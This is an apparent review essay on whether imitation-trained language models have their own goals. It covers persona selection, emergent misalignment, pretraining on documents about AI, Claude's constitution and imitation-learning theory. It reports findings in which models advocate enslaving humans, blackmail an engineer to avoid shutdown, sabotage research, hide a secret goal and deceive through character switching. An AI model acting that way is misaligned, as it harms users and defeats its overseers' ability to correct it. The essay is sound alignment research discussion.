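Pretraining selects weights that predict well, but it does not seem to make a network want to predict well. A network with that goal could make its own text easy to predict by writing the same word over and over. Base models that draw from their own probabilities mostly write text about as varied as what they read. Pretraining never rewarded them for making text more predictable, because the text was already fixed. Base models do sometimes get stuck in loops, but this can happen without any desire for predictable text, because a phrase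 that has occurred three times is likely to occur again.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report a related experiment at Anthropic. They wrote a message from a user who offers one of two tasks and flips a coin to decide which. Heads meant working out a dice probability, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to like, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply, which it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's message rather than reply to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference persisted across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The base model typically gave each result a probability of around 50%.

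A good predictor should favour neither side of a coin, and the base model favoured neither. The finished assistant predicted less accurately, and its predictions were skewed towards the outcomes that suited the assistant. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it wants above all to predict well, or that it is still purely a predictor. However, the result shows only wishful prediction, since nothing the model wrote could affect a real coin.

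### How fine-tuning settles on one character

Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the product behaves. They credit earlier work by Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others for the idea.

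A base model can act as a rough assistant without any fine-tuning. Earlier researchers put fourteen sample conversations in a base model's prompt, and it continued in the same helpful manner. In the vacuum cleaner example, this is like adding more sentences that a reviewer would write. Fine-tuning instead changes the odds the model starts with, so the character appears without the sample conversations.

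As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a model begins each reply with odds of 99 to 1 that the speaker is a conscientious assistant rather than a saboteur. Developers then train it on a reply that slips an unrequested security hole into a program, which a saboteur is 50 times as likely to do as a conscientious assistant. The odds fall to about 2 to 1, and after another such reply they are about 25 to 1 in favour of the saboteur. If the user had asked for insecure code to show to a class, both characters would have written it, so the odds would have stayed at 99 to 1.

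Real training changes weights in small steps rather than calculating odds. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only changes a predictor's estimate of who is speaking, but they cite a good deal of evidence for a looser version of this view. Researchers have found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much a model is acting as an assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional kinds of people. In one study, fewer than 1% of the internal features examined were specific to the fine-tuned model.

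Some of the behaviour also looks borrowed from human writing. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about what "our ancestors" ate. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. This is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and Claude's later training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model appears to have given the kind of secret goal an AI in a story would have, which is another reason not to rely on a model's statements about its goals.

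Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities for how much of an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from the character. At one end, the network has strange aims of its own and plays the Assistant as long as this serves them. People often draw this as a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system and the Assistant is like a program running on it, so any aims belong to the Assistant.

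An intermediate possibility is that training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or to simulate an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial is honest and Alice never answers the question, so the system deceives its users although neither character is dishonest. If assistants work like this, knowing everything about the assistant character's goals would not be enough to predict the system's behavior.

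Some evidence suggests that the network does not pursue hidden aims everywhere. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued the request as though it were a line in a code file, as a base model might. In such cases the assistant's helpfulness disappears and no other goal visibly replaces it. But the coin experiment shows that the assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own replies, and Marks and colleagues remain unsure which account is right.

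### When narrow training changes the whole character

Jan Betley and colleagues first reported what they call emergent misalignment in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, suggesting for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

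The 20% rate is for eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The example of the saboteur would lead us to expect this, since the same code is weaker evidence of bad character when somebody has asked for it.

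Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare features before and after harmful fine-tuning. A feature they named "toxic persona" had the strongest control over the misalignment. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. In pretraining text, this feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

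Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with RL, by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect advice. Since a reward contains far less information than a written answer to copy, they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some of these models' written reasoning. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

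Nadaf identified the relevant part of a model's internal activity before any harmful training, by having a 14-billion-parameter model read identical replies, described once as coming from a reckless speaker and once from a careful one, and recording how its activity differed. Blocking this part of the activity during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding it to the untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4%. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, so it did not isolate whatever makes the behaviour spread. The model had also already been through instruction training, so the experiment cannot show that pretraining created the structure. In a separate test, Nadaf did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found between models trained on insecure code with an educational purpose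 and those trained on plain insecure code. The first group gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the second.

Even if a model's bad character comes from human writing, more writing of that kind may not bring it out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible for misalignment in four open models, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial instructions and responses with the same content did. This fits character selection rather well, because a villainous reply given in the assistant's place is evidence about the assistant, whereas a story about a villain is only evidence that villains exist.

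Other results suggest that fine-tuning on harmful data does not simply replace a good character with a single bad one that is aware of being bad. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions respectively.

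Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that harmful fine-tuning also makes models worse at playing characters in general. They had models play each of 100 people and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so a fair part of the increase did not depend on the code being insecure.

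These experiments support the claim that models generalise according to human ideas about character. Only someone with such ideas would connect a hidden flaw in a program with a wish to enslave humanity. The experiments are much weaker evidence about goals, because they mostly recorded models' written answers to questions, and a model can recommend robbing a bank without working towards anything.

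### Changing what the text says about AI

An assistant learns early in fine-tuning that it is an AI, and pretraining has already taught it how writers expect AI systems to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether those expectations matter by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different text. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

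The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the scenarios drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the scenarios drawn from textbooks.

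| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

On the textbook questions, which are the fairer test, the good examples had a large effect and the bad ones had none. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their documents show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, which a model that has read almost nothing about AI would never have seen.

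The difference remained after all four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Perhaps later training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model already represents clearly.

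Choosing between two written options is very different from pursuing a goal. A model could choose by predicting what an AI in this sort of text would choose, and Tice and colleagues designed the questions to measure that prediction. Their models were small and were not trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The good documents also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, so any character they created was still easy to disturb.

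### Writing the character down

Anthropic has deliberately tried to create a suitable character. On 21 January 2026 it published a constitution for its Claude models, with Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also lists several Claude models as contributors. It is more than 35,000 tokens long (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Its existence had become public in late 2025, when a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of the model's values that it had learned in training.

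The constitution gives reasons as well as rules. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour if they are to use good judgement in new situations. During training, Claude uses the document to criticise and revise its own answers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as "a genuinely novel kind of entity" rather than as a science fiction robot or a digital human. This makes sense if assistants draw on characters they have read about, because few stories contain an AI that is comfortable being switched off or corrected. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to supply such a character.

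Anthropic also wants the values to become Claude's own. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes passages in which Anthropic hopes that Claude will have a "settled, secure sense of its own identity" and take ownership of its behaviour. However, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* web page acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document. Asking models whether they endorse the document reveals little about whether its values are their own, because a model trained to match it might well say that it agrees. An online guide to the document, also called *Claude's Constitution*, summarises a test in which Anthropic asked four models this question 25 times each. Claude Mythos Preview said yes every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly endorsed the document in only 16% of its responses.

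Tests of behaviour are more informative. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied scenarios in which a model can protect itself or reach its assigned goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting such temptations reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

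The examples that worked best were quite unlike the test. In them, a user faced a difficult ethical choice and the assistant gave careful advice, without having to act itself. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. They also led to better behaviour in a broader set of tests, so the model had probably learned more than how to recognise one kind of trap.

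In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They report that improvements of this kind lasted through later RL. They attribute the original failures to fine-tuning that mostly covered ordinary conversations. In their account, the model treated an unfamiliar scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do.

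Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research supports this explanation and is also rather worrying. The model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, but its training had evidently tied some of its good behaviour to that name.

### Would the character last in a more capable system?

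*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that character selection describes current models but argues that it will fail later. Pretraining text contains no examples of a real superintelligence. If developers use RL to make Claude far more capable than any person, the model will have to work out what a character like Claude would value in situations nobody has described. People's values also change as they learn, but by a different process. According to the essay, there is no reason to expect huge amounts of training on mathematics and programming to lead Claude to the values humans would reach through growth and reflection they endorsed.

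Commenters made two good replies. One was that nobody has seen a kind, superintelligent human either, so the same problem would arise if people enhanced their own intelligence. The other was that the motives strengthened by training would probably persist as a model's abilities grew. The model wouldn't suddenly discover that it was superintelligent and start guessing how such a being would act. The same commenter worried more about a character that had only pretended to be good and would stop once it had enough power.

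Byrnes thinks imitation explains the decent behaviour of current models, but in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he argues that this could not carry over to a superintelligence. He argues that either models will continue to get their abilities mainly from imitation and never go far beyond what people have written, or developers will find a way to make them search for whatever actions achieve a result. If developers do, he expects the influence of human text to fade. One commenter asked why a model could not imitate the way people pursue results, including their social instincts. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate what a person knows before and after a month of study, but not the general process of learning that connects the two.

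Marks and colleagues agree that much more training after pretraining could make the character a poorer guide to what a system will do. They had not noticed this during 2025, when such training grew a great deal. But they were relying on their impressions from daily work with the models rather than on measurements, and one year of growth is weak evidence about the much larger changes Byrnes has in mind.

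### Is a borrowed goal the model's own?

A goal copied from someone else can still be one's own. Someone who learned honesty from her parents is honest in her own right, and a finch that copied its tutor's song practises it by its own standard. People learn most of their goals from others, so if copying ruled out having a goal of one's own, they would have very few.

Another objection is that an assistant only plays a role, acting as if it had goals. We say that an actor playing Hamlet is pretending to want revenge because he has other wishes that the play does not affect, such as catching the last train home. If the shoggoth picture is right, and the network has its own aims behind the character, an assistant is pretending in much the same way. But if the network has no further aims, nothing is there to do the pretending, and it is hard to say how playing a character all the time would differ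 from being one.

Current assistants do not always play the character, however. Someone who values honesty does not usually stop valuing it when a story gives her another name, and 200 unrelated examples would not normally reverse her moral outlook. An assistant's goals can be its own in the sense that they come from its weights and appear without a prompt, as the coin experiment suggests, but they are much less stable than most people's goals.

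## Whether copying can correct its own mistakes

Having a goal helps an agent notice its mistakes. A woman who wants to reach the station and finds herself at the canal knows she has gone wrong, even if nobody ever showed her the way back. A system that only copies has no goal to check its progress against. It can recover from a mistake only if the behaviour it copied included such recoveries, and expert demonstrations tend to leave these out because experts seldom go wrong.

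### How small errors add up

Developers usually treat imitation like any other prediction problem, training the learner to predict the demonstrator's action in each of many situations. But once the learner acts for itself, its actions determine which situations come next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can therefore compound, and that the worst-case bound on how much worse the learner does than the demonstrator grows with the square of the task's length.

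Suppose an imitator copies a driver on a route of 100 steps. In situations the driver met, it picks the wrong action 1% of the time, and every step off the route costs 1. The bound is

extra cost ≤ error rate × steps² = 0.01 × 100² = 100

One factor of 100 comes from the imitator's 100 chances to go wrong, and the other from the up to 100 steps that a single error can spoil. This trip has only 100 steps, so a bound of 100 spoiled steps rules nothing out. If the imitator never recovers from its first error, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 37. On short routes, this number grows almost quadratically with length, from about 0.53 for 10 steps to about 1.97 for 20.

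Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of interaction instead. In Dagger, a later method of this kind, the learner drives and the demonstrator records what she would have done in each situation it reaches. This gives the learner examples of steering back from the edge of the road, which a good driver's own trips rarely include. If correcting an error adds about 1 to the loss, an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps adds about 1 in total. This only works for errors that can be corrected, so it wouldn't help once the car had gone into a canal.

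A base model has the same problem when it writes. It was trained on text written by people but has to continue text it generated itself, so one wrong line in a calculation puts it in a position that the original writer would never have reached. Human text does contain some recoveries, such as a forum post that ends "sorry, that should be 12". But editors have removed both the mistakes and the corrections from much published writing.

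### When the penalty shrinks

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic penalty is not inevitable. They analysed imitation with the loss that language models use, and asked how likely the imitator is to depart from the demonstrator anywhere in a run, instead of how often it errs per step. If R is the most that a whole run can cost, then

extra cost ≤ R × probability of any departure

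An imitator with a 1% chance of departing from the demonstrated behavior at each of 100 steps will depart at least once in about 63% of runs. If it instead has a 1% chance of departing at any point in the whole run, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, departures add at most 1 to the total loss on average.

For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ,

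extra cost ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here N is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. The length of the task affects the bound only through R. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.0085R, or 0.85 for the 100-step route. The older analysis gives a bound roughly 100 times as large.

Language models meet only some of the result's conditions. The learner should use the same weights at every step, which language models do. It must also be able to represent the demonstrator exactly, and no real network can do this for all the people whose writing it is trained on. If it can only come close, the effect of the remaining error may again grow with length, depending on how one measures closeness.

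People also don't write the same thing every time. When the demonstrator's choices are partly random, halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step counts, the number needed can again grow with the square of the length, unless single errors are easy to correct. Letting the learner ask for corrections does not remove this penalty in general.

Foster and colleagues trained expert networks and had identical, untrained networks copy them. The copies of a simulated walking figure and an Atari player did about as well on long tasks as on short ones. In the task most like language, closing a series of open brackets in the right order, the copies did worse as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences. A long program or argument is probably more like the bracket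 task than the walking task, because its later parts depend on its earlier ones.

Copying can fail much more badly in robots. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous*, in some stable systems, even when the expert is smooth and predictable, any smooth, predictable imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. That result concerns continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint, so it does not carry over directly to tokens, which are discrete.

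For language models, then, errors need not compound. But Foster and colleagues' guarantee works by making departures from the demonstrated behavior rare, and it doesn't make an imitator any better at noticing a departure when one happens.

### Mistaking a guess for evidence

An imitator's own error can make it more confident. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) traces this to demonstrators who know something the imitator does not.

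In their example, a player faces five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model of the expert's play isn't told which machine is best, so at first it chooses at random, with a probability of 0.2 for each.

Suppose the model chooses machine 3. In the expert's records, a choice of machine 3 is good evidence that machine 3 is the best. A model that treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence raises the probability that machine 3 is the best from 0.2 to 0.6 before the machine has paid anything. If the machine then doesn't pay, the probability falls only to 0.33, so the model assigns machine 3 a higher probability after losing on it than before choosing it. The correct probability after the loss is 0.08.

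The remedy is to count the results of one's own actions as evidence, but not the actions themselves:

- **Wrong:** new probability ∝ old probability × chance that the expert would choose this × chance of this result
- **Right:** new probability ∝ old probability × chance of this result

Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of 20 plays for each rule. With the wrong rule, two runs settled on a bad machine, and in one of those the model played machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. With the right rule, all three runs settled on the best machine.

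The wrong rule is for a model to treat its own words as evidence. The base model in the vacuum cleaner example followed this rule when it sampled the word "avoid" and became more confident that a reviewer was writing. This was harmless because the text had no real author for the model to be wrong about, but the rule is harmful when the hidden fact lies outside the text. For example, a programmer who writes that a function is called "load_settings" has usually checked the name. A model may write the same sentence as a guess and then continue as if the name had been checked.

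A model can learn the right rule if it acts during training and an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the correct action at each point the model reaches. This method resembles Dagger but is needed for a different reason. Dagger has no advantage once the learner copies the expert perfectly, but the delusion persists however large the network is and however many demonstrations it is trained on. Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case because it assumes that the learner has access to everything the demonstrator acted on.

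Recorded text alone cannot supply the corrections. Once the model does something the person in the record did not do, the record no longer shows what would happen next. Another record that begins with the model's action may come from someone who knew something different. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from records alone as an open problem unless one makes assumptions about what the demonstrators knew.

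They also think the delusion is often negligible in practice, because observations can reveal most of what the expert knew. It is less of a problem for a model that runs its program and reads the message "no such function" than for one that writes a long answer from memory.

### Copying a learner instead of an expert

So far the demonstrators have been experts. A record of somebody learning contains the mistakes and what the learner did about them. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained many RL agents, each on its own task, and saved everything that each agent saw, did and earned, from its first clumsy attempts to mastery. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict each agent's next action from a long stretch of its history:

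loss = −ln p(next action, given the earlier observations, actions and rewards)

Laskin and colleagues trained a network with the same loss used to pretrain language models, but on histories of agents' attempts and rewards. Because the agents improve over time, a good prediction of the next action is often a slightly better move than any in the history so far. After training, the researchers froze the weights and let the network act, with its own attempts and rewards as the history.

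In one task, the network had to find an invisible goal in a room of 9 by 9 squares. It could observe only its own position and had 20 steps per attempt. In another, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with 6,561 possible combinations of locations. It was trained on fewer than 2,000 of these combinations but got close to the best possible score when tested on mostly new ones. A third task used images of a three-dimensional pool with a hidden platform. The network's performance came within 13% of that of a system that had used a billion steps of RL to learn how to learn quickly.

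When Laskin and colleagues trained the same network only on the play of fully trained agents, it did much worse, failing to explore and learn in most of the tasks. They also gave both networks a history from a half-trained agent. The network that had copied experts continued at about the same level, while the one that had copied learners improved until it was nearly perfect. The network that copied learners needed a context long enough to hold two to four attempts, because a shorter one would not show improvement between attempts.

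An imitator can therefore correct its mistakes if it has copied systems that corrected theirs. The network's standard came from the reward in its context rather than from prediction, and the network acted on that reward because the RL agents it copied had done so.

It is less clear how general this learning is. The network may have learned that goals are hidden in rooms and how to search for them, rather than a method that would work on an unfamiliar kind of problem. Laskin and colleagues trained the network on ten-armed slot machines in which the odd-numbered arms usually paid best, then tested it on machines in which the even-numbered arms did. It learned nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, which suggests that the learning is broader, although the change between training and testing was small.

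Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, thinks the whole line of research is misleading. In a reply to a commenter, he imagines watching a friend take an hour and 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then beating the same opponent himself in five minutes. Watching would have taught him how to beat that opponent, but not how to learn. He suggests a test in which the training records end well before the agents master the task, to see whether the imitator goes on to outperform everything it was shown. He knows of no paper that reports this result.

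Commenters offered partial evidence against Byrnes, though neither example was quite the test he had asked for. One cited OmniRL, a 2025 system trained on randomly generated tasks. It adapted to standard test problems unlike its training tasks, but did no better than a decent RL agent trained on each problem. Another commenter trained a small network to imitate an algorithm for playing slot machines over 50 plays, and reported that the network kept learning until the hundredth play.

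### Whether a model can be surprised

Language models also adapt to feedback, which bears on one of Sutton's complaints. Patel said that you can ask a model what a user is likely to reply. Sutton accepted that it would answer, but said that models "won't be surprised by what happens", meaning that they won't change if something else happens. Patel's counterexample was a model that works on a mathematics problem, writes that its approach is wrong, and starts again.

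Writing "wait, that's wrong" proves little by itself, because people write it too. A better test is whether later attempts improve, and the 2026 game in which models guessed recipes for potions measured this. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with nearly every recipe correct, although its weights never changed. Its behaviour must have changed in response to results, including results it did not expect. As a claim about behaviour within one conversation, Sutton's statement is false. (Gemini had been through RL, so the game does not show that pretraining alone would be enough.)

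He is right about the weights, and so about any learning that would last beyond a conversation. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains, a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless the product saves notes. Developers cannot simply train the model a little after every conversation, because new training can abruptly wipe out old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in tiny networks 35 years ago.

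### What a person knows and how a person learns

Byrnes accepts that models adapt within a conversation. He claims, however, that they can imitate a person before and after a month of study but not the learning in between, or at least not in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he imagined a model that reads the diaries of 1,000 people as they study category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. He expects the model to learn the subject and all of beginners' common misconceptions, but not the general process of making sense of things.

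Byrnes's argument concerns a network that watches an RL agent learn an Atari game over a million steps. The agent changes its weights at each step, and later changes build on earlier ones. The network's own weights are frozen, so to continue the agent's progress it would have to reproduce all that learning in its temporary internal activity. Byrnes thinks a transformer cannot do this, though an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could.

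Byrnes also proposes an experiment in which a language model is trained only on text that does not draw on linear algebra, then given textbooks on the subject in its context and asked to build on them. He predicts that it would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, and he doubts that this is enough for so many steps of new understanding.

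The commenter who pressed Byrnes hardest replied that a model can write down what it has worked out, and its first layers can then read the result when it produces the next token. Long written reasoning gets around the limit on the number of steps this way. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer, because the model has to make sense of the whole context again for each new token, using the same weights. A person who takes notes also changes her brain, and her notes would not help her former self much.

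The commenter wasn't persuaded, and suggested that RL could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to look for a better explanation when one fails. This reply seems reasonable, because Byrnes's argument holds only if no set of notes could be good enough, and he supports that mainly with intuition about how hard the concepts are. Notes also don't have to contain a whole subject at once, because a model can work on one small part and rely on a stated result for the rest, as mathematicians often do.

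Another commenter argued that the limit Byrnes describes comes from the architecture, not from imitation, because a transformer with a certain number of layers can carry out only about that many steps of learning in one pass, whether it was trained by imitation or by RL. A network with a large memory that it kept revising might escape the limit. Byrnes agrees that such a network could exist in principle, but doubts that anyone could train it to imitate another learning algorithm in practice.

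He also offers some indirect evidence, writing in March 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new concepts. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the remark is a poor guide to what they can do now. But solving a famous problem would not show that a model can produce such concepts, because it might use ones already in its training data.

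When a commenter pointed out that models already do programming tasks that take people eight hours and involve learning an unfamiliar codebase, Byrnes denied that the model learns anything in such cases. He compared the model to a person who had read two billion lines of code and could do the job by recombining what she knew. But this makes his claim harder to test, since he can describe almost any success as recombination. The linear algebra experiment, which nobody has run, would be a fairer test because it fixes in advance what the model cannot already know.

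Some commenters would avoid the problem by letting the weights change. One cited a method that the company Sakana published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to a language model's weights. Byrnes did not think this amounts to building new concepts. He left open whether some other system that regularly trains on its own experience could work, but said the learning would then come from the procedure that selects the data and updates the weights, not from imitation.

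## Where a model's sense of better and worse could come from

A model that corrects its own mistakes needs a sense of better and worse, which can mean knowing what others consider better, ranking things consistently, or letting those rankings guide its choices. A wine merchant who doesn't drink has the first two, since she knows which bottles the critics prefer and never ranks one bottle above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. But her rankings don't affect what she orders with dinner, because she always orders water.

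A language model could know what people call better without ranking outcomes consistently, and it could rank them consistently without the ranking affecting what it does. It might also acquire these abilities at different stages of training. Only experiments on base models can show what imitation provides by itself, but most researchers have tested finished assistants.

### Reading a reward off a model's scores

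One reply to Sutton's argument is mathematical. Before a language model gives probabilities, it computes a raw score for every possible next token. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total:

p(a) = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose only three tokens are possible and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

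RL researchers use a formula of the same form to describe an agent that usually takes the best action but sometimes makes mistakes. The agent takes each action a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward, as in Q-learning. If people choose their words this way, given whatever they are trying to achieve, then a network that predicts their words perfectly must have scores equal to their Q plus a constant. The constant can differ between points in the text but must be the same for every token at a given point.

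In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used this correspondence to analyse training on human preferences, and showed that any language model behaves optimally, in this slightly random sense, for some reward. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied it to next-token prediction. They proved that a trained model's scores solve a standard problem in inverse reinforcement learning, so a reward can be calculated from them without further training.

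The calculation is a subtraction. Q covers the reward for this token and everything that follows, so removing the value of what follows leaves the reward for this token:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

Here s′ is the text with token a added, and V is the value of being at that point. For this kind of agent, V is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give ln 11.11, or about 2.41.

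Suppose a text is two tokens long and the three possible tokens score 2, 1 and 0 at each position. The reward for the first token is 2 − 2.41 = −0.41 if the model picks the highest-scoring token, and −1.41 or −2.41 otherwise. Nothing follows the second token, so its reward is its score. Picking the highest-scoring token twice gives a total reward of 1.59, and picking the lowest-scoring token twice gives −2.41. A network trained only to predict therefore contains numbers that rank some outputs above others.

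### What the scores leave open

The free constant affects how the reward is divided between tokens. Adding 5 to all the scores at the second position makes them 7, 6 and 5. The probabilities do not change, so neither does the training loss, and pretraining does not favour either version. But V at that point rises from 2.41 to 7.41. The reward for the most likely first token falls from −0.41 to −5.41, and the reward for the most likely second token rises from 2 to 7, so the total is still 1.59.

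Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ only in this way as equivalent, because they make the same policy optimal. Li and colleagues accept that even someone who knew exactly how people write could not recover the true reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar reward, with the same ambiguity, from supervised fine-tuning.

The comparison between complete answers to one prompt does survive. For a whole answer, the rewards add up to

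total reward = ln p(answer) + V(prompt)

In the example, ln p(answer) is −0.82 and V(prompt) is 2.41, and adding them gives 1.59 again. V(prompt) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer scores highest. But its value is arbitrary, so we can't use the scores to judge whether one situation is better than another. This is a serious gap, because an agent would use V to tell how it is doing, as Sutton requires.

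Once V(prompt) drops out of the formula, the "better" answer is the one the model is more likely to write. In a text full of confident mistakes about geography, "Sydney" may score higher than "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. Long answers also score badly, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer. At a typical probability of 0.6 per token, a 10-token answer has a log-probability of about −5 and a 100-token answer about −51, so "I don't know" could easily score higher than a correct proof.

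Even an untrained network that gives every token the same probability has a reward of this kind, so whether the reward is meaningful depends on the assumption about the writers. In the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the assumption is that the demonstrations come from experts and are near-optimal. This is reasonable for the selected examples used in supervised fine-tuning, but much less so for text from the web.

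### How often the likelier answer is the better one

Li and colleagues tested the derived reward on pairs of answers in which one was better, counting the answer with the higher total reward as the model's choice. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, chose correctly 70.2% of the time on average, about the same as the best of four reward models that developers had trained for the purpose (70.1%). It got 91.2% of the safety pairs and 84.7% of the chat pairs right, but only 56.7% in mathematics and 53.2% in code, compared with 50% for guessing.

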